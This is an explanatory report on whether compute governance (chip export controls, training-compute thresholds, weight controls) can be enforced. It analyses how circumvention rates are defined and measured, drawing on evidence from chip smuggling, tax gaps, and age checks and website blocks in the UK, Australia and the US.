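# Circumvention rates of digital regulations as evidence for the enforceability of compute governance

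## Compute controls and the argument from circumvention

Compute governance means steering the development of artificial intelligence (AI) by controlling chips, data centres, training runs, and access to any of these. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The European Union and California impose legal duties on developers whose models take more than a set amount of computation to train. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban the largest training runs worldwide.

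People who doubt that governments could enforce compute controls often point to how other digital rules have fared. Internet users get past age checks and national website blocks, and gambling sites move offshore. Circumvention means getting around a rule by any means, lawful or not. It includes evasion, which breaks the rule, as smuggling does, and avoidance, which stays within the letter of the rule, as renting chips abroad does where the law allows it.

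### What a training run needs

A current AI model is a huge formula whose adjustable numbers are called model weights. *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a Congressional Research Service report, reproduces the 2025 definition from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, which describes weights as numerical parameters that "help determine the model's outputs in response to inputs". Large models have hundreds of billions of weights, and some have trillions. The developer starts with random values and runs a piece of text through the model. A computer compares the model's prediction of the next word with the real one, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction, and repeats the process with more text. Nearly all of this is multiplication and addition, and most of the operations can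 be done at the same time, so chips that do many thousands at once finish far sooner than ordinary processors.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses the standard estimate, C = 6ND, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments that make up the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. Passing a token forward through the model takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working backwards to find the adjustments to the weights takes about four more. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion weights and took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which implies a training text of roughly 15.6 trillion tokens.

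Analysts commonly measure AI hardware in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip (H100e). An H100 can theoretically perform about 10^15 operations a second in the number formats usual for training. If a developer gets 40% of that in practice, which is a fair assumption, training Llama 3.1-405B would take about 3,000 years on one H100 and just under four months on 10,000. Developers prefer to put those chips in one place. Rahman explains that a single large cluster lets every chip exchange data with the others over very fast links, makes the run more resilient to hardware failures, and keeps maintenance on one site.

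The trained model is small by comparison. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1-405B is a file of about 810 gigabytes, which fits on one consumer hard drive. Anyone with the file and enough chips to load it can run the model or train it further without repeating the original training run.

Outsiders often cannot check how much compute was used to train a model. Meta and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published their figures, but for OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5, Rahman has to rely on estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI of 2.1 × 10^25 and 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP respectively.

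### Limits on chips, on training and on weights

Governments can intervene before training by limiting who may get chips. Export controls do this by requiring the seller to apply to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a licence. Where BIS applies a "presumption of denial", it will probably refuse the application.

Compute thresholds subject developers to a duty or a ban above a stated amount of training compute, or of chip capacity in one place.

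Controls on weights, the last kind, govern who may receive a finished model and how well its owner must guard it. In January 2025, the United States added export controls on the weights of closed-weight models (those whose developers keep the weights private) that took more than 10^26 operations to train. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the wider rule that contained these controls, and in November 2026 it deleted the classification for weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The EU instead requires developers of the most capable models to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

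### Thresholds in law and in proposals

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers who train general-purpose models with more than 10^25 FLOP, but these duties don't prohibit the training. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the threshold is a proxy for capability. The law presumes that a model above it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and so poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model is an exception. Unless the model is exempted, the developer must evaluate it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

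The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes delays to the duties for high-risk AI systems, among other changes. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the threshold for general-purpose models did not change. The Commission can change that threshold without a new law. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, with tens of models about to exceed it, and that the Commission had not committed to doing so.

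California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The definition, which the California Department of Technology reproduces, counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training by reward) as well as the original run. By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-5 would fall below this threshold. Developers above it must publish transparency reports and report critical incidents, and the law protects whistleblowers. Only a "large frontier developer", one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also write and publish a safety framework. Penalties run up to $1 million.

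SB 53 was also still in force in mid-November 2026, according to Moses (2026) in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, which also notes that a US Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier-AI laws, which were inspired by SB 53 according to Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) in *Trust but Verify*. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws with California's. The California figure could change soon, because the Department of Technology must give the legislature a review of the definitions by 1 January 2027. The department must also consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify that a model falls under the law.

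A US federal order had set a reporting requirement at the same 10^26 threshold, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It was in effect only from October 2023 to January 2025.

The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues is far stricter. It would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10^22 FLOP up. It would also forbid keeping more than 16 H100e together outside a monitored site, a quantity that cost about $500,000 in 2025. Several existing models exceed the proposed training limit, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and because better algorithms extract more capability from the same compute every year.

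The last column of the table applies the working assumption above, 40% of an H100's paper speed, to a run of 90 days.

| Training compute | Rule | What happens above the line | H100s to reach it in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Treaty draft | Approval and monitoring | about 3 |
| 10^24 FLOP | Treaty draft | Ban | about 320 |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act (in force) | Notification, testing, risk reduction, security | about 3,200 |
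| 10^26 FLOP | California SB 53 (in force) | Transparency and incident reporting | about 32,000 |

### US chip export controls, October 2022 to November 2026

Export controls have the longest enforcement record of any part of compute governance. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes how the United States cut China off first from advanced chips, then from the tools for designing and making them, and then from the components for building those tools. The dates below, up to August 2025, come from the Congressional Research Service.

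- **October 2022.** BIS imposes licence requirements on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China. They cover Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia brings out the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, with the link between chips cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. DeepSeek trains on the H800.
- **October 2023.** BIS rewrites the limits around a chip's total processing performance and its performance density, which catches the A800 and H800. Nvidia announces the H20 for China the next month.
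- **December 2024.** BIS adds high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips need, and puts 140 more Chinese entities on its Entity List of foreign parties to whom exports require a licence.
- **January 2025.** The AI Diffusion Rule sorts the world into three tiers, with a cap on total computing power for most countries. BIS abandons it in May.
- **April 2025.** Nvidia learns that it needs a licence to sell the H20 in China, which in effect bans the chip. In August BIS reverses course and approves sales, on terms that give the US government 15% of the proceeds.
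- **8 December 2025.** President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, in exchange for a 25% fee, as the law firm Pillsbury recounts.
- **15 January 2026.** The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaces the presumption of denial for the H200 and comparable or weaker chips with case-by-case review. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what US customers have received, an independent US laboratory must test every shipment (a sample is enough), and the buyer must screen remote users. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, said in a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".
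- **19 November 2026.** A new rule extends licensing to chips for data centres anywhere that supply significant computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies, and formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule.

Whether a Chinese purchase of Nvidia chips is evidence of circumvention depends on the model and the date of sale. A Chinese company that bought H20s in February 2025 did so lawfully, but shipping the same chips in June without a licence would have been evasion. Nvidia designed the H800 to avoid the controls, and selling it to China was legal for about a year. A count of Nvidia chips in China that doesn't sort them by model and date of sale therefore reflects US policy as much as circumvention.

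### The argument and the reply

The argument from circumvention is that compute rules will fail because people get around other digital restrictions quickly and in large numbers. They use virtual private networks (VPNs), which make their traffic appear to come from another country, and the services they want move to hosts abroad. Where a rule covers goods, buyers turn to smugglers and shell companies (firms with little or no real business, which hide who is buying). AI is digital too, the argument goes, and its developers have far more money and skill than a teenager with a VPN.

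Robi Rahman of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to the most dangerous AI development, raises the related worry that enforcement "would be rendered ineffective if the regulated developers could hide their computing hardware". Most compute rules are written on the assumption that regulators can find large clusters, and Rahman agrees that the largest data centres are impossible to hide because of their size and power use. But newer training methods need much less communication between sites, so a developer might spread one run over many small ones. In response, Rahman recommends chip tracking, whistleblowing, forensic accounting and tighter registration rules.

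Karen Sutter sees a version of the problem in existing controls. In the Congressional Research Service report, she writes that by targeting particular companies and performance levels, BIS has "left gaps in controls and enabled corporate workarounds". One of her examples is Honor, a phone business that Huawei sold in November 2020, while Huawei was on the Entity List, to a consortium tied to the Chinese government. BIS did not list Honor, which resumed licensing technology from US firms.

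The simple reply is that chips are physical objects that someone has to make, ship, house and power. Very few firms can make them. Nvidia designs the leading AI chips and relies on one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, to produce them. Scher and colleagues base their treaty on this point, arguing that verification is practical because "AI chips are expensive and specialized" and a frontier training run takes thousands. A year earlier, Scher and Thiergart (2024) made the same case in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calling the chip supply chain "narrow and amenable to monitoring". They would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, partly because they share Rahman's concern that many modest sites could work as one.

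The two sides are closer than they may appear. Scher and Thiergart also wrote for MIRI, and Rahman's paper proposes an amendment to the treaty draft rather than a case against it. Scher and Thiergart's reply concerns only chips. An 810-gigabyte file of model weights can be copied and moved without a factory or freight, and for weights they look instead to security strong enough to stop the file from leaving the data centre.

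## Defining and measuring a circumvention rate

A circumvention rate is the share of regulated people, transactions or volume that gets round a rule in a stated period. Each part of this definition requires a choice, so careful analysts can report very different rates for the same rule.

### The rule, the party it binds and the breach

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required certain social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. *Early days, early insights* (2026), the first evaluation of the law by the online safety regulator, eSafety, explains that children and parents face no penalties. The duty falls only on platforms, so a 14-year-old with an Instagram account has broken no rule. Instagram hasn't necessarily broken one either, because a platform can take reasonable steps and still miss some children. The share of children with accounts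 therefore doesn't measure how often the law is broken.

US chip controls raise the same difficulty across a border. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), an estimate of chip smuggling to China, notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China. The same server can therefore be exported illegally from California and then sold legally in Shenzhen.

A breach can also be unintentional. The UK tax authority divides its "tax gap", the difference between tax owed and tax paid, by the behaviour behind it. Its *Tax gaps* (2025) attributes 31% of the 2023–24 gap to carelessness, 15% to honest error and 14% to evasion. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) doesn't have the data to make this split, according to *Tax Gap* (2024), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. A count of export breaches could likewise combine firms that lied about a customer with firms that failed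 to check.

### Four ways a rule can fail

Evasion and avoidance are both circumvention, but only evasion breaks the rule. An exporter who names a Malaysian customer on the paperwork for servers bound for China evades export controls, whereas Nvidia's sales of the H800 to China before October 2023 were avoidance.

Non-enforcement occurs when the party that should apply the rule doesn't, so nobody needs to circumvent it. When eSafety asked Australian children why they still had accounts, the most common answer was that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Fewer had used a VPN, perhaps because they had no need to.

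Displacement moves the activity to another service, place or method. Three months after the Australian law took effect, children were using messaging apps and online games more often than before. This counts heavily against the law if its aim was to protect children from strangers, but much less if it was to get them away from algorithmic feeds.

Real cases often mix these. *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026*, by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, describes pornography sites that are gaining users because they have not introduced the age checks the law requires. The users' move to these sites is displacement, while the sites are in breach. More investigators would help against evasion but not avoidance, which a government can stop only by rewriting the rule.

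Official tax gap estimates differ in whether they include avoidance. The UK estimate includes it, at £0.7 billion or 1% of the total, while the US estimate excludes legal avoidance by definition. The two headline figures are therefore not directly comparable.

### Share of what?

The choice of denominator can change a circumvention rate more than any measurement error. Suppose, using invented numbers, a country bans sales of an AI chip to a rival. In one year the manufacturer ships 1.2 million of these chips to 400 customers in 3,000 orders. Eight of the customers are shell companies, which place 30 of the orders and send 60,000 of the chips to one developer in the rival country. That developer needs 100,000 chips for the training run the ban is meant to prevent.

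| Denominator | Calculation | Circumvention rate |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 8 of 400 | 2% |
| Orders | 30 of 3,000 | 1% |
| Chips shipped | 60,000 of 1.2 million | 5% |
| Chips the developer needs | 60,000 of 100,000 | 60% |

The manufacturer can truthfully report that 95% of its chips went to permitted users, while the developer has enough chips to finish a planned 90-day run in 150 days, if it uses them equally well. Whether a two-month delay makes the ban worthwhile depends on the ban's tolerance, meaning how much circumvention can occur before the ban no longer achieves its purpose.

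For compute governance, the most useful denominator is usually what the evader needs, but this is also the hardest to establish because developers rarely publish their requirements and better algorithms reduce them every year. The calculation also assumes that one developer gets all the smuggled chips. If ten developers shared them equally, each would have 6% of what the run needs, but the smuggled chips would still be 5% of those shipped.

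Published figures also depend on the denominator. *Children’s circumvention behaviours online* (BMG Research, 2026), a survey of 11- to 17-year-olds for the UK government, found that 27% of those who had bypassed an age check had done so by changing their apparent location, which is 10% of all children. Epoch AI's central estimate of the chips smuggled to China equals about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity and about a third of China's.

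An average can also hide large differences within a rule. Americans pay about 85% of their federal taxes voluntarily and on time, which implies a shortfall of 15%. But according to GAO, taxpayers misreport about 1% of income when third parties such as employers report substantial information about it to the IRS, and about 55% when third parties report little or nothing. A 15% estimate of noncompliance with a new tax would therefore probably be much too high or much too low. A better estimate would use the rate for the kind of income the new tax most resembles.

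The numerator also depends on whether a survey counts attempts or successes, and whether it covers the past three months or a whole lifetime. A count of children who have "ever" bypassed a check treats a child who once typed a false birth date the same as one who does it every week.

### When to measure

Circumvention changes over time, so a rate should be given with a date. Its course can be described by how long it takes, from the start of the rule, to reach the first breach, the peak, and a settled level.

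Daily users of VPN apps in the UK doubled to around 1.5 million after stricter age checks began in July 2025, then fell to 900,000 by November, according to Ofcom figures cited by BMG Research. An estimate based on the peak would have greatly overstated the lasting increase, though the November figure was still above the starting level.

Some circumvention routes can also stay popular longer than others under the same rule. The Phoenix Center, a US think tank, studied web searches after American states introduced age checks for pornography sites. The rise in searches for "VPN" lasted about 20 weeks, while the rise in searches for free pornography, which can lead to sites that ignore the law, showed no sign of fading.

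Smuggling takes longer to build up than a surge in app downloads. Epoch AI cites an analysis from late 2023, a year after the first broad US chip controls, which estimated that fairly few chips were being smuggled and predicted that the number would grow. Newspapers found widespread smuggling in 2024. An early study of those controls could therefore have been accurate for its own year but a poor guide to the next.

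The recorded date of the first breach is the date of the earliest breach anyone discovered. The starting point can also be unclear, because people may act before a rule takes effect. eSafety ran its "before" survey in November and December 2025, but it had been writing to platforms since August about preparing to remove children's accounts. If some children had already left, the measured fall in account holding would be too small. Chip buyers have a stronger reason to act early, since they can stockpile before a ban begins.

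### How to measure conduct that people hide

Surveys are the most direct method. They can reach people whom no authority has caught, but respondents may conceal what they did, exaggerate it or misunderstand the question. BMG Research had parents begin the survey and then pass the device to their child, except for some of the 16- and 17-year-olds. Children may have answered more cautiously as a result. 4% of children reported no VPN use at first but later said they had used location-changing tools to pass an age check. BMG Research suggests that they may have been more open because the later question stressed that nobody would share their individual answers. Parents knew about only some of the circumvention, with 25% saying that their child had got round a check, compared with 39% of the children.

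Surveys can also overstate circumvention. More than half the children said they had chosen a service to sidestep age checks, but BMG Research accepts that some may have been thinking of sites that didn't need an age check. Surveys are of little use for measuring chip smuggling, because smugglers are few and have strong reasons not to answer.

Traffic and app data don't depend on honest answers, but they record devices rather than motives. BMG Research notes that nobody knows whether children or adults drove the British VPN spike. Many people also use VPNs without circumventing anything. Among children who had used one, the most common reason was privacy, at 30%, while 22% cited access to age-restricted sites or apps. A count of VPN users therefore overstates circumvention of age checks. It can also miss people, since some households run a VPN on their Wi-Fi router, which an app count may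 not register.

The counts can be less reliable than they appear. Ofcom gets its VPN figures from one commercial supplier, Apptopia, and had no supplier before it, so it has no earlier series to compare them with. An Ofcom spokesperson quoted by ISPreview, a broadband news site, said that Apptopia estimates usage with models trained on a combination of several data sources.

A fall in website traffic is also ambiguous. The Independent reported that Pornhub's unique visitors fell by 31% in one month after the UK's age checks began. Some of the lost visitors may have given up pornography, and others may have found a different site. Anyone who got around the checks with a VPN would have appeared to be visiting from abroad, so a count of British visitors would wrongly show them as having left.

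Comparing places that have a rule with places that lack it helps to separate the rule's effect from other changes at the time. In *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026) used this method to study US state laws that require age checks for pornography sites. They compared a state that had such a law with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of states without one, which estimates what would have happened without the law. The difference between the two after the law is the estimated effect. After three months, searches for the largest site that complied were 51% lower than in the synthetic control, searches for a large site that did not comply were 48.1% higher, and searches for VPNs were 23.6% higher.

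These percentages don't cancel out, because each has its own base. If a state had 1,000 searches for the first site and 200 for the second, it would lose 510 searches for the first and gain 96 for the second. Searches also don't measure use directly. Lang and colleagues found that search interest in the two pornography sites closely tracked estimates of actual visits, but someone who searches for a VPN may never install one.

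Chip controls don't allow such a clean comparison because the market is global. A chip smuggled into China is one that a buyer elsewhere did not get, so the controls also affect the comparison countries. If a treaty covered every country, there would be no countries outside it to use for comparison.

Prices are another clue. If a banned chip costs more inside the country than outside, buyers are paying for the seller's risk and trouble, and for scarcity. Epoch AI puts resale prices in China at roughly 1.5 to 2 times what the server manufacturers charge. A premium is good evidence that the controls make chips harder to get, but it doesn't show how many get through. The premium could be high because very few chips get in, or because many are smuggled in but demand is greater still. A falling premium could mean that smugglers have become more efficient, or that the United States has allowed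 more lawful sales.

### Scaling up from known cases

When authorities and journalists have uncovered some cases, an analyst can estimate how many remain hidden:

**Estimated total = known cases × share that are true ÷ detection rate**

The detection rate is the share of all breaches that authorities or reporters ever discover. Suppose that prosecutors and journalists have alleged the smuggling of 100,000 chips, and that 80% of those, or 80,000, reached the forbidden country. The total number of chips smuggled then depends on the detection rate.

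| Detection rate | Calculation | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80,000 ÷ 0.10 | 800,000 chips |
| 25% | 80,000 ÷ 0.25 | 320,000 chips |
| 80% | 80,000 ÷ 0.80 | 100,000 chips |

The evidence is the same in every row, but the highest estimate is eight times the lowest. An error in the detection rate changes the estimate most when the rate is low. Raising the rate from 10% to 15% lowers the estimate by about 267,000 chips, while raising it from 75% to 80% lowers it by fewer than 7,000.

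Nobody can observe the detection rate directly, because that would require counting the undetected cases. Epoch AI bases its central estimate of 25% partly on estimates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and acknowledges that it cannot tell from the evidence whether the true rate for chips is nearer 10% or 80%.

Tax authorities have a better starting point because they can audit people at random, but their examiners still miss a lot. Random IRS audits implied that underreporting by individuals lost $145 billion a year in tax in 2014–2016. The IRS then compared examiners to estimate what a hypothetical best examiner would have found, and raised the figure to $278 billion. By that estimate, the audits had caught about 52% of the missing tax overall, and only 43% of the tax missing from people who run their own unincorporated businesses.

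IRS officials told GAO that they don't know whether this correction is too high or too low. A breach that every examiner overlooks goes undetected, and wrongly reported breaches inflate the estimate. In a pilot, the IRS had specialists in very wealthy taxpayers review the same returns as its usual examiners, and the two groups generally flagged different problems.

A sudden increase in scrutiny can also put an upper limit on the detection rate. If a scandal leads investigators to look hard at one group of companies, and they find three times as much fraud there as in similar companies elsewhere, ordinary scrutiny was catching at most a third of the fraud. This inference holds only if the group was no more dishonest than the others.

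The rate must also match the thing counted. For example, investigators might find every large smuggling operation but only one in ten small ones. Suppose they know of one large operation that moved 90,000 chips and ten small ones that moved 1,000 each, or 100,000 chips in all. There would then be 100 small operations, and the true total would be 190,000 chips. But investigators would have found only 11 of the 101 operations, or about 11%, and an analyst who divided 100,000 chips by that rate would get roughly 918,000, nearly five times the true total.

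Investigators may also discover a violation long after it happens. Epoch AI expects a fairly high detection rate for smuggled chips, partly because catching a repeat smuggler exposes earlier shipments. Late discovery makes the count more accurate, but it doesn't undo any training already done with the chips. When a government hires more investigators, known cases can rise while smuggling falls.

### Questions to ask of any quoted rate

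- Whom does the rule bind, and did that party break it?
- Does the figure cover evasion only, or also avoidance, non-enforcement and displacement?
- What is it a share of, and how large would it be as a share of what the evader needs?
- Does one attempt count the same as routine use, and does a failed attempt count at all?
- How long after the rule began did someone measure it, and had people already started to adapt beforehand?
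- Who collected the data, and which people or shipments could they not see?
- What would have happened without the rule, and how does the analyst know?
- If the total comes from known cases, what detection rate did the analyst assume, where did it come from, and what happens to the answer at half that rate?

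## How often people get round age checks and national blocks

Age checks and national website blocks are the usual examples in the argument from circumvention, and they have the best data. Researchers can survey users, track their browsing, or give them a means of circumvention and count how many use it. The resulting rates range from 10% to about 95%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the studies counted, and some of the highest figures describe rules that hardly anyone was applying.

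### British children and weak checks

Since July 2025, the UK's Online Safety Act has required "highly effective" age checks to keep children from seeing the most harmful content on services they are likely to use. Uploading an identity document or using software that estimates a person's age from their face can qualify, but ticking a box or typing a date of birth does not.

BMG Research surveyed 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 through online panels between 18 and 29 May 2026. The sample included 270 extra VPN users, whose answers it weighted down to match their share of the population. Overall, 39% of children said they had got round an age check at some point, and another 14% had tried and failed, so about three in four of those who tried succeeded. Among 11- and 12-year-olds, 28% said they had got round a check, compared with 43% of older children.

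Most of these successes were against checks that the Act doesn't accept. More than half of all children had encountered a tick box or a request for their date of birth, while 45% had encountered one of the stronger checks. The most common method, used by 24% of all children, was to pose as someone else, usually by giving a false date of birth. Only 11% of those who posed as someone older mentioned using a parent's or relative's identity document, and 6% mentioned altered images or disguises. If those shares hold for everyone who posed as someone else, about 3% of all children used a parent's or relative's document and about 1.5% used altered images or disguises.

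The 10% who had changed their apparent location are probably the largest group to have got past a strong check. The true share who got past one could be higher. About 23% of all children had both met a strong check and got round a check of some kind, but the survey doesn't show whether it was the same check. The survey also covered each child's whole life, so some successes date from before the Act's duties began.

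The children rated the two kinds of check very differently. Of those who had been asked for government identification, 86% thought it effective at stopping people their age, while 54% of those who had been asked to tick a box thought that ineffective.

The number of daily VPN app users, adults included, surged from about 650,000 to 1.5 million, then fell to 900,000 by November 2025. That fall reversed about 70% of the increase but left daily use almost 40% above its starting level. BMG Research's later figures suggest that some of the new users were children. Of the children who had ever used a VPN, 29% had started seven to twelve months before the survey, a period that includes July 2025, and 23% had started in the year before that period. Children therefore started using VPNs at about two and a half times the monthly rate in the later period. Children also take up VPNs as they get older,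 so part of that rise would have happened without the Act.

Ofcom, which enforces the Act, concluded in July 2026 that highly effective checks work when services implement them properly, though no single method removes the risk of circumvention. It also said that social media companies had failed to enforce their own minimum ages. Some services infer a user's age from behaviour, but Ofcom objects that this can only work after a child has signed up and used the service long enough to provide evidence of their age. This weakness will matter more if the UK goes ahead with its own ban on social media for under-16s, which could start in 2027.

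### Australian accounts that nobody checked

Australia's ban is a direct test of such a rule. eSafety surveyed the same 803 children, aged 10 to 15, just before the law took effect in December 2025 and again in March and April 2026. The share with an account on at least one restricted platform fell by about a fifth, from 52.4% to 42.1%. YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat lost account holders, but the falls at Instagram and Facebook were small enough to be due to chance.

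Use of the platforms fell much less, from 85.9% to 81.5%. But the law restricts accounts, and a child can watch YouTube without logging in. Before the ban, a third of the children were already using a restricted platform without an account of their own. The figure for use therefore overstates circumvention, although it better shows whether the ban has kept children away from social media.

eSafety asked those who still had accounts how they had kept them. Half (50.2%) said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18.2% said it had got their age wrong. Another common answer, at 37.1%, was that they had listed their age as 16 or over. This is circumvention, but it works only where a platform takes the child's word, and eSafety had told platforms before the law began that a self-declared age was not enough.

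A separate study, reported by the news site EducationHQ, is consistent with this. Only about two-thirds of adolescents had encountered any age verification, and the most common form was declaring their own age. Between 15% and 19% said they had used a fake account.

Other surveys suggest lower compliance than eSafety's, partly because they surveyed older children or asked a different question. One by the Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide prevention charity, counted only children who had accounts before the ban (Fortune, 2026). Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026) surveyed teenagers twice and reported in *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* how many 14- and 15-year-olds were complying with the ban.

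| Survey | Sample | Date (2026) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| eSafety | 803 children aged 10–15 | March–April | 42.1% had an account, down from 52.4% |
| Molly Rose Foundation | 1,050 children aged 12–15 | March | More than 60% of earlier account holders still had access to at least one platform |
| Bursztyn and colleagues, first wave | About 970 teenagers aged 13–18 | March–April | About 25% of 14–15s adhered |
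| Bursztyn and colleagues, second wave | 792 teenagers | June | About 5% of 14–15s adhered |

The most favourable figures come from The Star's *Australia reports early success as under-16 social media accounts fall 37%* (2026), which cites eSafety research showing that account ownership fell from 49.7% to 31.3%. These figures appear to come from eSafety's survey of parents, *Under the new age restrictions* (2026). Parents are a less reliable source here, and the ban may have made them even less reliable, since eSafety's evaluation found that the share of parents who didn't know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3% to 33.3%.

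The most striking result in the table is the fall in adherence from 25% to 5% in two months. Max Planck Society's *Social media*, an account of the same study, gives the figures as 27% and 6%. It also reports that the share of 14- and 15-year-olds who had used a banned platform in the past week rose from 64% to 92%. Just over half of the June sample (423 of 792) had also taken part in April. Including new participants could have made the fall look larger than it was, but adherence also fell sharply in a group of 93 teenagers who answered both times, presumably the 14- and 15-year-olds among the 423 repeat participants. That group is small, but the fall is far too large to be explained by its size alone.

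Bursztyn and colleagues explain the collapse as a coordination problem. On average, teenagers said they would leave the platforms if about two-thirds of their peers did. They estimated that 30% had left, which was close to the truth but well below that threshold. Someone who quits early finds that most friends have stayed, and goes back. That leaves fewer people off the platforms, which gives the rest another reason to return. Among those who had initially quit, 44% said they would come back if only a third of their peers did. Teenagers also tended to associate quitting with lower status, as 45% thought that those who quit were less popular and only 4% thought they were more popular.

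Peer pressure could work so quickly only because the platforms let children keep their accounts or open new ones. In the same study, 60% of 14- and 15-year-olds had not lost a single account, and 75% of teenagers thought the ban was easy or very easy to bypass. Among those still using the platforms, 22% said that parents, older siblings or other adults had helped them set up a new account after they lost the first.

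Platforms faced little risk of being fined in the first year of Australia's social media ban. In March 2026, eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* named Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. To have them fined, the regulator must prove systemic non-compliance in court, according to its *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*. The commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, told a Senate inquiry that such cases were unlikely to succeed while she could not compel platforms to hand over key documents (Maguire, 2026, *Australian regulator says weak powers hinder social-media ban cases*).

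By then the government had proposed giving the regulator stronger powers to demand evidence and doubling the maximum penalty from A$49.5 million, according to Reuters' *Australia Toughens Kids' Social Media Ban, Doubles Potential Penalties for Tech Firms* (2026). On 20 October, the communications minister said that Inman Grant was using new powers to prepare a case over all five services. Stanciuc (2026), in *Social media ban*, reported that Inman Grant had not yet filed one, ten months after the law took effect. Two weeks later, Australia's highest court was hearing challenges to the ban, according to ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026).

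Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says it is complying with Australia's social media ban. In August it said it had removed more than 750,000 underage accounts, and The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026) gives a figure of 1,536,000 for the first year. These are large numbers for a country of Australia's size, but they don't give a circumvention rate, because one child can have several accounts and a child who loses one can open another. Stanciuc cites data published in August in which teenage TikTok use fell by one percentage point.

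Australia's experience is therefore largely a case of non-enforcement. Some children lied about their age or borrowed an account, but half of those who kept accounts had faced no check. The figures are little evidence of how many would get past a platform that seriously tried to keep them out. They show how long a handful of large, well-known companies can go without applying a rule when the regulator lacks the power to inspect their records. A compute rule that binds a few chip makers and developers could fail in the same way.

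### What American adults did when Pornhub closed

Surveys depend on what people are willing to admit. A better method is to track the same people before and after a restriction. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) does this using browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 American internet users. The records cover 2022 to 2024, when many states began to require age checks for pornography sites. Pornhub responded by blocking everyone in most of those states, including adults. Its two largest competitors, XVideos and XNXX, continued to operate without checks.

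Brown and colleagues compared devices in states where Pornhub had closed with devices in states where it was still open, from 16 weeks before each closure to eight weeks after. If time spent on a site moved in parallel in the two groups before the closure and then diverged, the difference is the effect of the closure. Each panel member's location came from registration details, so someone who turned on a VPN still counted as living in the same state.

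They then sorted the time people had spent on the 25 most popular adult sites by what happened to it afterwards. The last column of the table covers only time spent on sites that later restricted access.

| What happened to the time | Out of every 100 hours | Share of time on restricted sites |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on sites that never restricted access | about 50 | – |
| Continued on restricted sites, probably through VPNs | about 30 | 59% |
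| Moved to unrestricted sites | about 10 | 21% |
| Stopped | about 10 | 21% |

Non-enforcement again accounted for the largest share of viewing without age checks. Half of all viewing took place on sites that ignored the law, so their visitors had no check to get round. VPN use came second, and switching to other sites was a distant third. Almost all the viewing time that switched went to XVideos and XNXX. Brown and colleagues found no meaningful shift to the more than 200,000 smaller adult sites in their data.

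The circumvention rate is 30% or 59%, depending on the denominator. The 59% figure is better for judging a block that a site actually applies, because it excludes time that the block didn't affect. Most of these adults broke no rule by getting round the block. The laws bind websites, and Pornhub chose to shut out people who could lawfully have watched.

The panel doesn't record VPN use, so Brown and colleagues infer it from the time people in blocked states kept spending on blocked sites. Some of that time could have been spent on the page announcing the closure, but those visits should have fallen as people learned of the block, and the effect hardly changed after the first week. The panel also misses private browsing, and 87% of its devices are desktops although most visits to Pornhub come from phones, so the estimates may not hold for viewing in general.

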